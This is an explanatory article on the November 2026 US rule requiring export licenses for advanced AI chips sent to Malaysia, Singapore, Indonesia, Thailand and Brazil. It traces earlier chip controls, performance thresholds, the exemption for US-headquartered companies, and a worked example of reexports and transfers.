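# US license requirements for AI chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

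## How did US chip controls treat the five countries before November 2026?

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require an export license for advanced AI chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips go to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. The requirement is part of an interim final rule, which takes effect before the government considers public comments and may be revised afterwards. The rule also places restrictions on data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the choice of countries by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion is the movement of chips to a buyer, place or use that the export rules do not allow.

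Before November 2026, a Malaysian or Brazilian company with no Chinese parent could in practice buy Nvidia's most powerful chips without anyone applying for a US license. Nobody in the US government seems to have decided this for the five countries in particular. It resulted from four years of rules against China. The government extended those rules to other countries using lists it had drawn up for other purposes, then extended them to the whole world, and then declined to enforce them for most buyers.

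### The agency, the license and the reach abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rules are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets BIS put rules into effect without the usual public comment period. When companies complained about the speed of the first chip controls, BIS (2023) answered that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to stockpile equipment and parts. BIS does not always draft the rules it issues. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the November 2026 rule, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

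A license is the US government's permission to export a specific quantity of an item to a specific recipient for a specific use. Most US exports don't need one. Whether an export does depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. For each license requirement, BIS also publishes a review policy that tells applicants roughly what to expect. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless something looks wrong. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Case-by-case review carries neither presumption. Because review policies differ, two countries can both be "subject to a license requirement" while one receives chips routinely and the other receives almost none.

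The controls also apply outside the United States. They would have little effect otherwise, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but relies heavily on factories in Taiwan. For example, a Taiwanese manufacturer might build a server around Nvidia chips and sell it to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it to a data center in Malaysia. The server never enters the United States, but it is subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made item when it is what BIS calls the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or when it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. An advanced Nvidia chip meets this condition because chip designers use American design software and the Taiwanese factories use American machines.

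Once the EAR cover the server, they also cover its later moves. The trip from Taiwan to Singapore is a reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another), and so is the trip from Singapore to Malaysia. If the dealer instead sells the server to another company in Singapore, the sale is an in-country transfer. Any of these can require a US license, and whoever reexports or transfers the server must get it, even if they aren't American.

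The foreign direct product rule also has a geographic condition. It brings a foreign-made chip under the EAR only if the chip is bound for a destination or buyer that the rule specifies. The October 2023 version specified China and certain other countries, but none of the five. BIS widened the condition to the whole world in January 2025. It kept that scope in November 2026 while removing most of the provisions introduced with it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If BIS had dropped the worldwide scope without replacing it, the new requirement would have covered a chip shipped from California to Malaysia but might have missed the same chip shipped from Taiwan.

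### Which chips count

The EAR's control list gives every controlled item an entry number. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Products listed elsewhere for another reason, such as encrypting data, carry a ".z" suffix if they also contain such a chip. Following Executive Order 14434, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so "SI items" in the November 2026 rule refers to the same chips.

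The regulation measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C), and these operations make up most of the work of training or running a neural network. Manufacturers count each one as two operations on their datasheets, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the datasheet figure. The bit length is the size of the input numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives.

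The main server version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, but multiplying by 8 gives about the same TPP. Including the bit length keeps a chip from looking more powerful merely because it works with smaller numbers. Nvidia's datasheet also lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit work, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data, and the regulation counts performance without it.

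A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern processes. The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting the same computing power from a larger number of small, dense chips. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is a little over 19 and it easily meets both tests. Its predecessor, the A100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold. A second band, 3A090.b, covers some less powerful data center chips.

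### 2022 and 2023: the controls spread around the five

How the controls treated a shipment depended on the buyer's parent company as well as the buyer's address. The table shows how they applied to 3A090.a chips going to any of the five countries, leaving aside sanctions on named companies and bans on military uses.

| Period | Buyer without a Chinese parent | Buyer with a Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|
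| October 2022 to November 2023 | No license | No license |
| November 2023 to May 2025 | No license | License, presumption of denial |
| May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | License on paper, not enforced | License, though some exporters doubted it until May 2026 |
| From 19 November 2026 | License, unless a qualifying US-headquartered company | License |

BIS announced its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They applied to China and Macau and changed nothing for the five countries. BIS said the controls were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. Whether the 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip depended partly on how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. A year later, BIS dropped the link-speed test and adopted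 the TPP and density thresholds.

That revision, which BIS released in October 2023 and which took effect on 17 November, made two changes that matter for Southeast Asia. The first extended the license requirement to more countries. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, and the requirement, which had covered China and Macau, now covered all of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also in A:5 or A:6, the lists of closer partners. BIS said it wanted to stop chips from passing through these countries to China. Sellers now had to apply for a license, but they could expect approval for most buyers in the newly added countries outside D:5. The presumption of denial applied to D:5 and Macau, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there.

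None of the five countries was in D:1, D:4 or D:5. This fits Morrison Foerster's account of the November 2026 rule, which describes BIS as restoring the license requirement for those groups and then adding "five additional countries". In Southeast Asia, Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Burma were all in D:1, so from November 2023 exporters needed a license to send a server full of H100s to Hanoi but not to Kuala Lumpur. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which also had large data center plans, were in D:4. Singapore was, if anything, favored, as a member of A:6.

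Malaysia and Vietnam were probably treated differently because BIS used existing country lists, not because it judged Malaysia to be safer. BIS had a new concern, that chips were reaching China through third countries, but it describes the D groups as covering national security concerns (D:1), missile proliferation (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). A country with good relations with Washington and no missile problem would not appear in any of these groups, even if it had many electronics traders.

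The other change required exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere outside the listed groups if they had "knowledge" that the chips were for an entity headquartered in Macau, China or another D:5 country, or for one whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) was headquartered there. This applied to all five countries. BIS said it wanted to keep such companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training their AI models. For example, a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Johor was free to buy H100s in October 2023, but a month and a half later its supplier needed a license that BIS would refuse by default.

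This was a limited safeguard for the five countries. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller could not avoid the rule by ignoring warning signs, but the test still depended on what a seller could find out about a customer's owners. It did not cover a buyer with no Chinese parent who resold the chips, unless the seller had reason to suspect the resale. It also did not cover rental. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR.

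BIS expected the 2023 revision to add only about 200 license applications. It had estimated that the 2022 controls would bring in 1,700 a year, but the actual number in the first year was lower.

### The AI Diffusion Rule: a license for everywhere

In its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the license requirement from selected countries to all countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send 3A090.a chips to any end user in any destination. It also added controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply.

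BIS argued in part that country lists had failed, citing "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled destinations to buy chips. It also held that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, carries some risk of theft or diversion whatever the destination, even an ally with strong export controls. It weighed these risks against the benefits of letting trusted foreign companies have large numbers of chips and the need of American developers to build some of their clusters abroad. The license requirement was therefore universal, but exceptions and review policies varied with the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient agreed to.

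In effect, this created three tiers. The United States and eighteen allies, including Japan, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Taiwan, were in the top tier, and companies based there could obtain chips with few obstacles. China, the other D:5 countries and Macau were in the bottom tier. All five countries in the November 2026 rule were in the middle tier, along with most of the rest of the world, including Switzerland, Poland and Israel.

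Under ordinary licenses, each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million over the three years from 2025 to 2027. That equals 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, enough for a fair-sized national computing program but small next to the largest single data centers companies were then planning. Small orders did not count toward the cap, because a license exception let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s. Large operators could avoid the cap by qualifying as "validated end users" with approved security. Only companies based in the top tier could get the most generous form of this status, and even they could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

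For Malaysia or Brazil, the AI Diffusion Rule would have been tighter than the November 2026 requirement in one respect, because it set a numerical cap, which also applied to a hundred or so other countries. The rule already favored American cloud companies over local ones, and that preference is the only feature of the tier system that clearly survives in the later requirement, in a much simpler form.

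### May 2025: a rescission that left the text in place

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. BIS also said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime, so no exporter ever had to comply. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

A press release cannot amend a regulation, though, and BIS published no amendment for eighteen months. The worldwide license requirement stayed in section 742.6 of the EAR. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes BIS's position as a policy of non-enforcement, not a formal rescission. So from May 2025 on, a shipment of H100s to a Thai-owned data center in Bangkok still formally needed a license, although BIS had promised not to pursue anyone for lacking one.

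The 2023 license requirement for companies with Chinese parents was originally in section 744.23 of the regulations. In January 2025, BIS made the license requirement universal through the AI Diffusion Rule. A separate requirement for Chinese-owned companies in Malaysia or Singapore became redundant for the strongest chips, and BIS folded it into the new worldwide provision in section 742.6. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide provision, which raised the question of whether it had also unintentionally stopped enforcing the older requirement.

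Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes the period that followed as one of uncertainty about the rules for advanced computing exports. The uncertainty mattered in practice in the five countries because they were outside the D groups. Chips sent to a data center in Vietnam had needed a license before 2025 whether or not the owner was Chinese. For a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia, the parent company was the only ground for requiring a license that had ever been enforceable.

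In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to require licenses for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand, out of concern that companies were smuggling them on to China. According to the report, the draft would have accompanied the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule and let companies from the United States and some friendly countries keep shipping to both places without a license for a few months. BIS did not issue the rule that year. The November 2026 rule is similar enough that it appears to be based on the draft, with Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil added, but no published document confirms the connection.

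### January 2026: easier sales to China, from the United States only

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) next relaxed its policy toward China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January 2026, moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read and write its own memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP of about 15,800, but it has more and faster memory. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, which suggests that BIS based the 21,000 limit on it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above that limit.

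The conditions require the exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, and that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are exported. The recipient must screen its customers, and the applicant must list any remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or several other countries. BIS forecast 100 additional applications a year.

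The policy allowing licensed H200 sales to China could do little to take pressure off the five countries, because it covers only exports from the United States. If the owner of an H200 server already in Singapore wanted to reexport it to Shanghai, the license application still faced a presumption of denial. BIS also expressly kept that presumption for Chinese-headquartered companies located outside China. A Chinese company could therefore hope for a license to receive H200s in Shanghai, under conditions, while its subsidiary in Malaysia could expect a refusal for the same chips. A Malaysian-owned company could buy Blackwell chips without a license, though no one could expect a license to sell those chips to China.

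### May 2026: the guidance on Chinese companies abroad

In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to questions by confirming that it was still enforcing the November 2023 license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies, including their subsidiaries, for the strongest chips. The promise of May 2025 had never covered that requirement, because it applied only to what the AI Diffusion Rule had newly imposed and the requirement was older than the rule.

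Accounts differ on whether there had been a gap in the meantime. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had moved to close a "year-old potential loophole" it had created, and that the best American chips might have been reaching subsidiaries of Chinese AI firms in places like Malaysia for almost a year. It added that nobody knew how many. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) put the gap at 18 months, which is too long counting from the May 2025 announcement, and cited a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed there had been any gap.

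The officials have the stronger legal argument, because the requirement was in the regulations throughout. BIS also referred to it in print in January 2026, when it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies abroad, and it would be odd to keep a policy for reviewing applications that nobody had to file. The other reading would also have an absurd result, because the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement only for the stronger 3A090.a chips. If the May 2025 announcement had suspended it, a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore could have bought the best chips without a license but would still have needed one for the weaker chips in 3A090.b.

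A valid license requirement can still fail to stop shipments if sellers believe that the agency has waived it. Greenberg Traurig writes of "industry-wide confusion" and the possibility of inadvertent violations, and BIS probably wouldn't have issued guidance on a weekend if everyone had read the rules its way. In the guidance, BIS referred exporters to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which the firm took as a hint that enforcement might follow. BIS also told genuine data center operators that they did not have to stop using, storing or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice". This allowed Chinese-owned facilities already running in the region to keep using their chips, provided they otherwise complied with the EAR, and makes it less likely that anyone will establish how many chips arrived during the year in question.

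The guidance confirmed in writing that BIS was still not enforcing the worldwide requirement for everyone else in the five countries. An Indonesian telecom company or a Brazilian data center operator with no Chinese parent could keep buying without a license until 19 November.

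## What does the November 2026 rule require for shipments to the five countries?

Since 19 November, sellers have needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to any of the five countries even if the buyer has no Chinese owners. They also need one to resell the chips inside those countries. Sellers who use the exemption for American-headquartered companies can ship without a license but have to report the shipment.

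The requirement is one part of a 132-page document, by the count of Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security divides the rule into four parts:

- A license requirement for chips going to data centers, in any country, that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or to their subsidiaries.
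- The license requirement for the five countries.
- Stricter presumptions for chip factories and packaging companies about what kind of chip they are making.
- The formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule's chip factory provisions also affect the five countries, though less obviously. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2025, created a presumption that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips, but a factory could overcome this presumption in several ways. BIS has removed some of those ways for chip designers located in places where AI chip shipments require a license, which now include the five countries. A design firm in Singapore or Penang that wants a Taiwanese factory to make an ordinary processor may therefore find it harder to show that the processor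 isn't an AI chip. Morrison Foerster adds that the location of the designer's ultimate parent company can also matter.

By contrast, ending the AI Diffusion Rule loosened license requirements for most of the world. A Polish or Philippine company with no Chinese parent no longer faces even a formal license requirement for an H100, unless the chips are for a data center covered by the new control.

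### Dates, authorship and vocabulary

BIS dated its press release Sunday 15 November 2026. The rule went on public display the next day, as President Trump set off for the Philippines and China to meet President Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Exporters had three days to read it before it took effect on Thursday 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register, its official gazette. The public can comment until 19 January 2027 (the sixtieth day, 18 January, is a federal holiday).

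BIS did not need an emergency to issue the requirement for the five countries as an interim final rule, because it relied on its power under the Export Control Reform Act. Johnson cites the American Action Forum, a think tank, as saying that agencies often reserve such rules for "emergencies and other times of need". The requirement does not look like a response to a sudden emergency if, as Bloomberg reported, the Commerce Department had a draft covering Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025.

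In the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, had directed and written the rule. Other departments routinely comment on export rules, but an agency does not normally announce that others wrote its regulation. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The press release does not explain the arrangement or why BIS mentioned it.

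None of this weakens the rule legally. The Federal Register document names Commerce and BIS as the issuing bodies and lists BIS officials as the contacts for questions. An exporter who is unsure about a passage therefore has to ask BIS, which attributes the text to someone else.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence" to mean simply "AI", although AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. In a footnote, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributes its wording to the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

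### Which items and which moves need a license

BIS placed the requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1) of the EAR, among the controls that it justifies by "regional stability". The requirement is destination-based, meaning that it applies because of where an item is going. The older requirement for companies with Chinese parents, as BIS wrote it in 2023, depended on what the seller knew about the buyer. If a seller ships an H100 to Jakarta, BIS can now show a violation by proving only that the chip went to Indonesia and that no license, exception or exemption covered it. BIS no longer has to prove that the seller had reason to suspect a resale to China, and the seller cannot defend the shipment by showing that the buyer seemed honest.

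The rule clearly covers the most powerful chips, including Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips (entry 3A090.a), and the servers and circuit boards that contain them (4A090). An AI server that also encrypts data may instead be a ".z" item, under 5A002.z or 5A992.z.

It is less clear whether the requirement covers the weaker data center chips in 3A090.b. BIS says it applies to "advanced SI items". In its May 2026 guidance, BIS used the equivalent phrase, "advanced computing items", for the ".a" and ".b" parts of both entries and the related ".z" items, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. Morrison Foerster reports that the data center control in the November 2026 rule also covers both groups of chips. However, the worldwide requirement that BIS has just removed applied only to the ".a" items. An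 exporter of weaker chips would be safest assuming that the five-country requirement covers them.

Entry 3A090 also covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, in 3A090.c. The data center control does not include 3A090.c. In its summary of the five-country requirement, BIS refers to advanced semiconductors and does not mention memory sold on its own.

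The requirement also covers related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. In the EAR, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as design files or manufacturing instructions. Emailing controlled design files for an AI chip to an engineer in Penang can therefore be an export. A company that only uses an AI model over the internet does not receive such technology.

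The requirement applies to exports from the United States, reexports from other countries and in-country transfers. Much of the rule's reach comes from covering in-country transfers, because smuggled goods often change hands several times before they leave a country. The owner of a server that reached Bangkok in 2024, when no license was necessary, can keep using it for the same purpose, but selling it to another Thai company today requires a license.

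For shipments out of the five countries, the license requirement depends on the destination. A server sent from Malaysia to Thailand needs a license because Thailand is one of the five. The requirement does not cover a server sent from Malaysia to the Philippines, although other controls may apply.

### How BIS will review applications

How difficult the requirement is to satisfy depends mostly on the review policy, which is the least settled part of it. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives no review standard for the five countries. It promises case-by-case review only for applications under the data center control, which is in a different section of the EAR (744.24).

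Section 742.6(b)(10)(iii) sets the review policy for items under section 742.6(a)(6)(iii). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended that paragraph in January 2026 to ease H200-class sales to China, but the change offers little guidance on how BIS would treat an application to ship Blackwell servers to a Brazilian bank.

The closest precedent is the October 2023 policy for the D:1 and D:4 countries, under which most buyers could expect approval. BIS has placed the five countries alongside those groups, so a presumption of approval for locally owned buyers would fit that policy. But BIS selected the five because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there, which is a reason to review applications for them more strictly than those for a country like Vietnam.

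Under a presumption of approval, a Malaysian telecom company would mainly face a delay, paperwork and questions about its customers. Under case-by-case review, it could not promise its customers that the chips would arrive, and a lender might hesitate to finance the data center for them. Until BIS has decided a fair number of applications, nobody outside the government will know how the policy works in practice.

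There is less doubt for buyers with a Chinese parent company, because the new requirement gives them no easier route than they already had.

### License exceptions and goods already on their way

A license exception in the EAR lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a license. The AI Diffusion Rule created three for AI chips, called AIA, LPP and ACM. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS has removed "a number of license exceptions" from that rule while keeping ACM.

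The Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) exception covers chips that companies send for development, production or storage outside the arms-embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It is especially important for Malaysia, where many factories package and test chips for foreign companies. Without ACM, a chip company might need a license every time it sent unfinished AI chips to Penang for packaging. The exception does not help a data center that wants to run the finished chips.

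BIS appears to have dropped the low processing performance (LPP) exception for small orders, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. If so, a university in São Paulo that wants a single eight-chip server now needs a license, though the same order would have been exempt under the Biden administration's much broader system. The data center control has a minimum size, measured in TPP, but BIS has not described a minimum for the five-country requirement.

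An older exception may help with some less sensitive products. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced Notified Advanced Computing, an exception for certain weaker chips and for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as the fastest gaming cards. Because the exception predates the AI Diffusion Rule, rescinding that rule would not by itself remove it. But the bureau wrote it for countries in the D groups, so sellers can use it for shipments to the five countries only if its terms now cover them.

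BIS also made a temporary allowance for qualifying shipments already en route, which Morrison Foerster describes as a conditional 30-day savings clause. Counted from 19 November, it would end on 19 December 2026. BIS commonly includes such clauses when it tightens a rule, so that shipments do not become illegal in transit. The AI Diffusion Rule had one for shipments that had lost a license exception (JD Supra, 2025). In earlier rules, BIS has typically required the goods to be aboard a carrier, under an actual order, on the day the change took effect. A server still in a Taiwanese warehouse on 19 November would not meet that requirement, even if the customer had already paid for it.

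The rule's 90-day period is for data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and want to continue. A distributor with an unfilled order from Jakarta cannot use it. Some early coverage suggested that sellers had a longer grace period than the rule gives them. Johnson, for example, wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain licenses.

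### An example: servers from Taiwan to Malaysia

Whoever ships or transfers the goods usually has to apply for the US export license, and that company or person may be outside the five countries. The Straits Times, however, summarized the rule as requiring companies in the five countries to apply.

Suppose a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Johor orders 20 servers, each with eight H100 chips, from an assembler in Taiwan. The company has no Chinese or American parent and rents its computers to Malaysian businesses.

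The foreign direct product rule brings the servers under the EAR, so shipping them to Johor is a reexport, and the assembler needs the license. The assembler will have to tell BIS who is buying the servers, who will use them and for what, so the cloud company must supply much of the information. The cloud company also has a legal reason to make sure the assembler has the license, because the EAR forbid anyone to buy, store or use an item knowing that its shipment broke the rules.

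Buying the servers through a dealer in Tokyo would not change their destination under the EAR. Malaysia is the destination whether they travel straight from Taiwan to Johor or stop in Tokyo on the way, regardless of where the dealer sends the invoice.

Two years later, the cloud company wants newer machines and offers the old ones for sale. The table shows how the five-country requirement would apply to each move, assuming that no one involved has a Chinese or American parent company and that no license exception applies.

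| Move | What the EAR call it | License needed for this destination? | Who must get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assembler sends the servers from Taiwan to Johor | Reexport | Yes | The assembler |
| The cloud company sells them to another company in Malaysia | In-country transfer | Yes | The cloud company |
| The cloud company sells them to a company in Thailand | Reexport | Yes | The cloud company |
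| The cloud company sells them to a company in the Philippines | Reexport | No | Nobody |
| The cloud company keeps them and rents computing time to a Malaysian bank | None | No | Nobody |

People will probably be most surprised that the sale of used servers inside Malaysia needs a US license, since the buyer and seller are both Malaysian companies. The assembler's original license does not cover the sale, because BIS granted it for a particular user. The cloud company would still need a license to sell the servers if it had bought them in 2024 without one.

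If the buyer in Malaysia were instead a subsidiary of a qualifying American company, the cloud company could sell without a license, provided it met the reporting conditions. If the cloud company planned to rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese AI developer, the data center control would also apply to the original shipment.

### Adding countries, and the penalties for tolerating evasion

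A smuggler who finds Malaysia too difficult can ship through a neighbor that is not on the list, as in this example's sale to the Philippines. Any list of countries has this weakness, and BIS has tried to allow for it by letting the Secretary of Commerce designate further countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The power is broad. The Secretary has to consult only one of the two officials and needs neither one's agreement. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributes the existing list to the risk of diversion but sets no measure of that risk, such as a number of smuggling cases or a volume of unexplained imports. It also describes no procedure for a country to qualify for removal, though BIS could always amend the rule. A government that wants to stay off the list or be removed from it therefore has to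 guess what would satisfy the US government.

BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The threat is not limited to the five, and it covers evasion of the data center control as well as smuggling. Commerce says that it will monitor for such countries and consider several responses:

- restrictions on imports
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
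- for foreign companies and people involved in evasion, temporary export bans or a place on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive specified US-controlled items

Import restrictions are the most surprising item here, because BIS usually controls exports. They would let the United States punish a country for failing to police its chip trade by restricting imports of its other goods, such as furniture or electronics. A lower export control status could also affect many goods unrelated to AI, because the EAR use the same country groups to decide which license requirements and exceptions apply to them. Singapore could lose its place in the favored group A:6.

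BIS promises only to "consider" these measures, and "tolerate" is a vague standard. A government might want to stop the smuggling but lack the inspectors to find smuggled servers or the legal power to seize them. BIS does not say in its summary whether it would count that as toleration.

BIS can act more easily against individual companies, because it does not have to accuse a government of anything. Within days of the rule taking effect, the United States put seven Southeast Asian entities, three of them based in Malaysia, on a trade restriction list over concerns about the diversion of advanced computing products (The Star, *US imposes export restrictions on three M'sia-based entities*, 2026).

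## Which shipments to American companies are exempt?

A seller can send advanced AI chips to the five countries without a license if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, and if the seller meets a reporting requirement. An American cloud company can therefore keep receiving Blackwell servers at a data center in Johor, while a Malaysian competitor must wait for its supplier to get a license.

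The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes in its summary that the requirement does not apply to chips "destined to" such companies. Morrison Foerster more precisely describes an exemption for transactions with a qualifying "ultimate consignee" or "end user". In the EAR, the ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods, and the end user is the party abroad that receives and ultimately uses them. Neither term covers freight forwarders or other intermediaries.

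The seller's nationality makes no difference. A Taiwanese assembler can use the exemption to supply an American company's Malaysian subsidiary, but an American server maker can't use it to supply a Malaysian bank. If a dealer in Singapore orders servers for an American cloud company that has already agreed to buy them, the dealer is probably an intermediary, and the exemption should apply. If the dealer orders them before it has a buyer, there is no American end user to name, so the shipment to Singapore needs a license.

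### What makes a company American

BIS already uses this test to decide which buyers count as Chinese. A Chinese company's subsidiary counts as Chinese wherever it operates, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). By the same reasoning, a Malaysian subsidiary of an American company counts as American under the exemption.

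BIS's summary does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent". In ordinary use, a company's headquarters is where its managers run it, not necessarily where it is registered or listed. On that reading, a company registered in the Cayman Islands but run from California would qualify, while one run from Singapore and listed on Nasdaq would not. If a registered address were enough, smugglers could easily pass the test by registering a company in Delaware, which anyone can do within days.

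Some ownership structures are harder to classify:

- A data center company in Kuala Lumpur that an American cloud company and a Malaysian utility own in equal shares may have two parents, or none that counts as "ultimate".
- An American private equity fund may own most of an operator headquartered in Singapore. Whether the fund is a "parent company" or merely an investor could decide whether the operator is exempt.
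- A Japanese group may have a subsidiary with a real headquarters in Texas. Because the two parts of the test are joined by "or", the subsidiary seems to qualify even though its ultimate parent is Japanese.

A Chinese company would gain little by buying chips through a Texas subsidiary. The subsidiary might be exempt from the five-country requirement, but its supplier would still need a license under the older requirement for companies with Chinese parents. Under the new data center control, BIS also expects chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers, so a careful seller should already know who owns the buyer.

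### What the seller has to report

The exporter, reexporter or transferor has to make the report, according to Morrison Foerster. When servers go from Taiwan to an American company in Johor, that is normally the Taiwanese assembler. If an American company moves servers from its own site in Singapore to its own site in Johor, it is the reexporter and has to report the move, even though the owner has not changed.

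The summary from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentions only "certain reporting requirements", without specifying what a report must contain, when it is due or who receives it. The timing matters because advance notice would let BIS stop a suspicious shipment to a supposedly American buyer, while a later report would only give it a record to check against what its inspectors find. The EAR already contain both kinds of duty. Exporters using the Notified Advanced Computing exception for China must notify BIS before they ship, which gives it a chance to object, and exporters of some other sensitive goods report twice a year on what they have already shipped.

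Even a late report would be useful, because it may be the US government's first official notice that a server exists. Exporters file declarations with the government for goods leaving the country, but a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia never enters the United States.

Sellers also have a strong reason to take the reporting requirements seriously, because BIS exempts a shipment "provided" that the seller meets them. If that word is read literally, a seller who ships to a clearly American buyer but fails to report has made an unlicensed export.

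### An American company's own data center in Johor

The easiest case is an American cloud company that owns a data center in Johor through a Malaysian subsidiary, which also buys and runs the servers. The subsidiary is both the ultimate consignee and the end user, and its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, so the suppliers can ship without a license if they report.

BIS's summary includes no condition on the nationality of the cloud company's customers. A Malaysian bank can therefore rent time on these chips, although a supplier would need a license to sell them to the bank.

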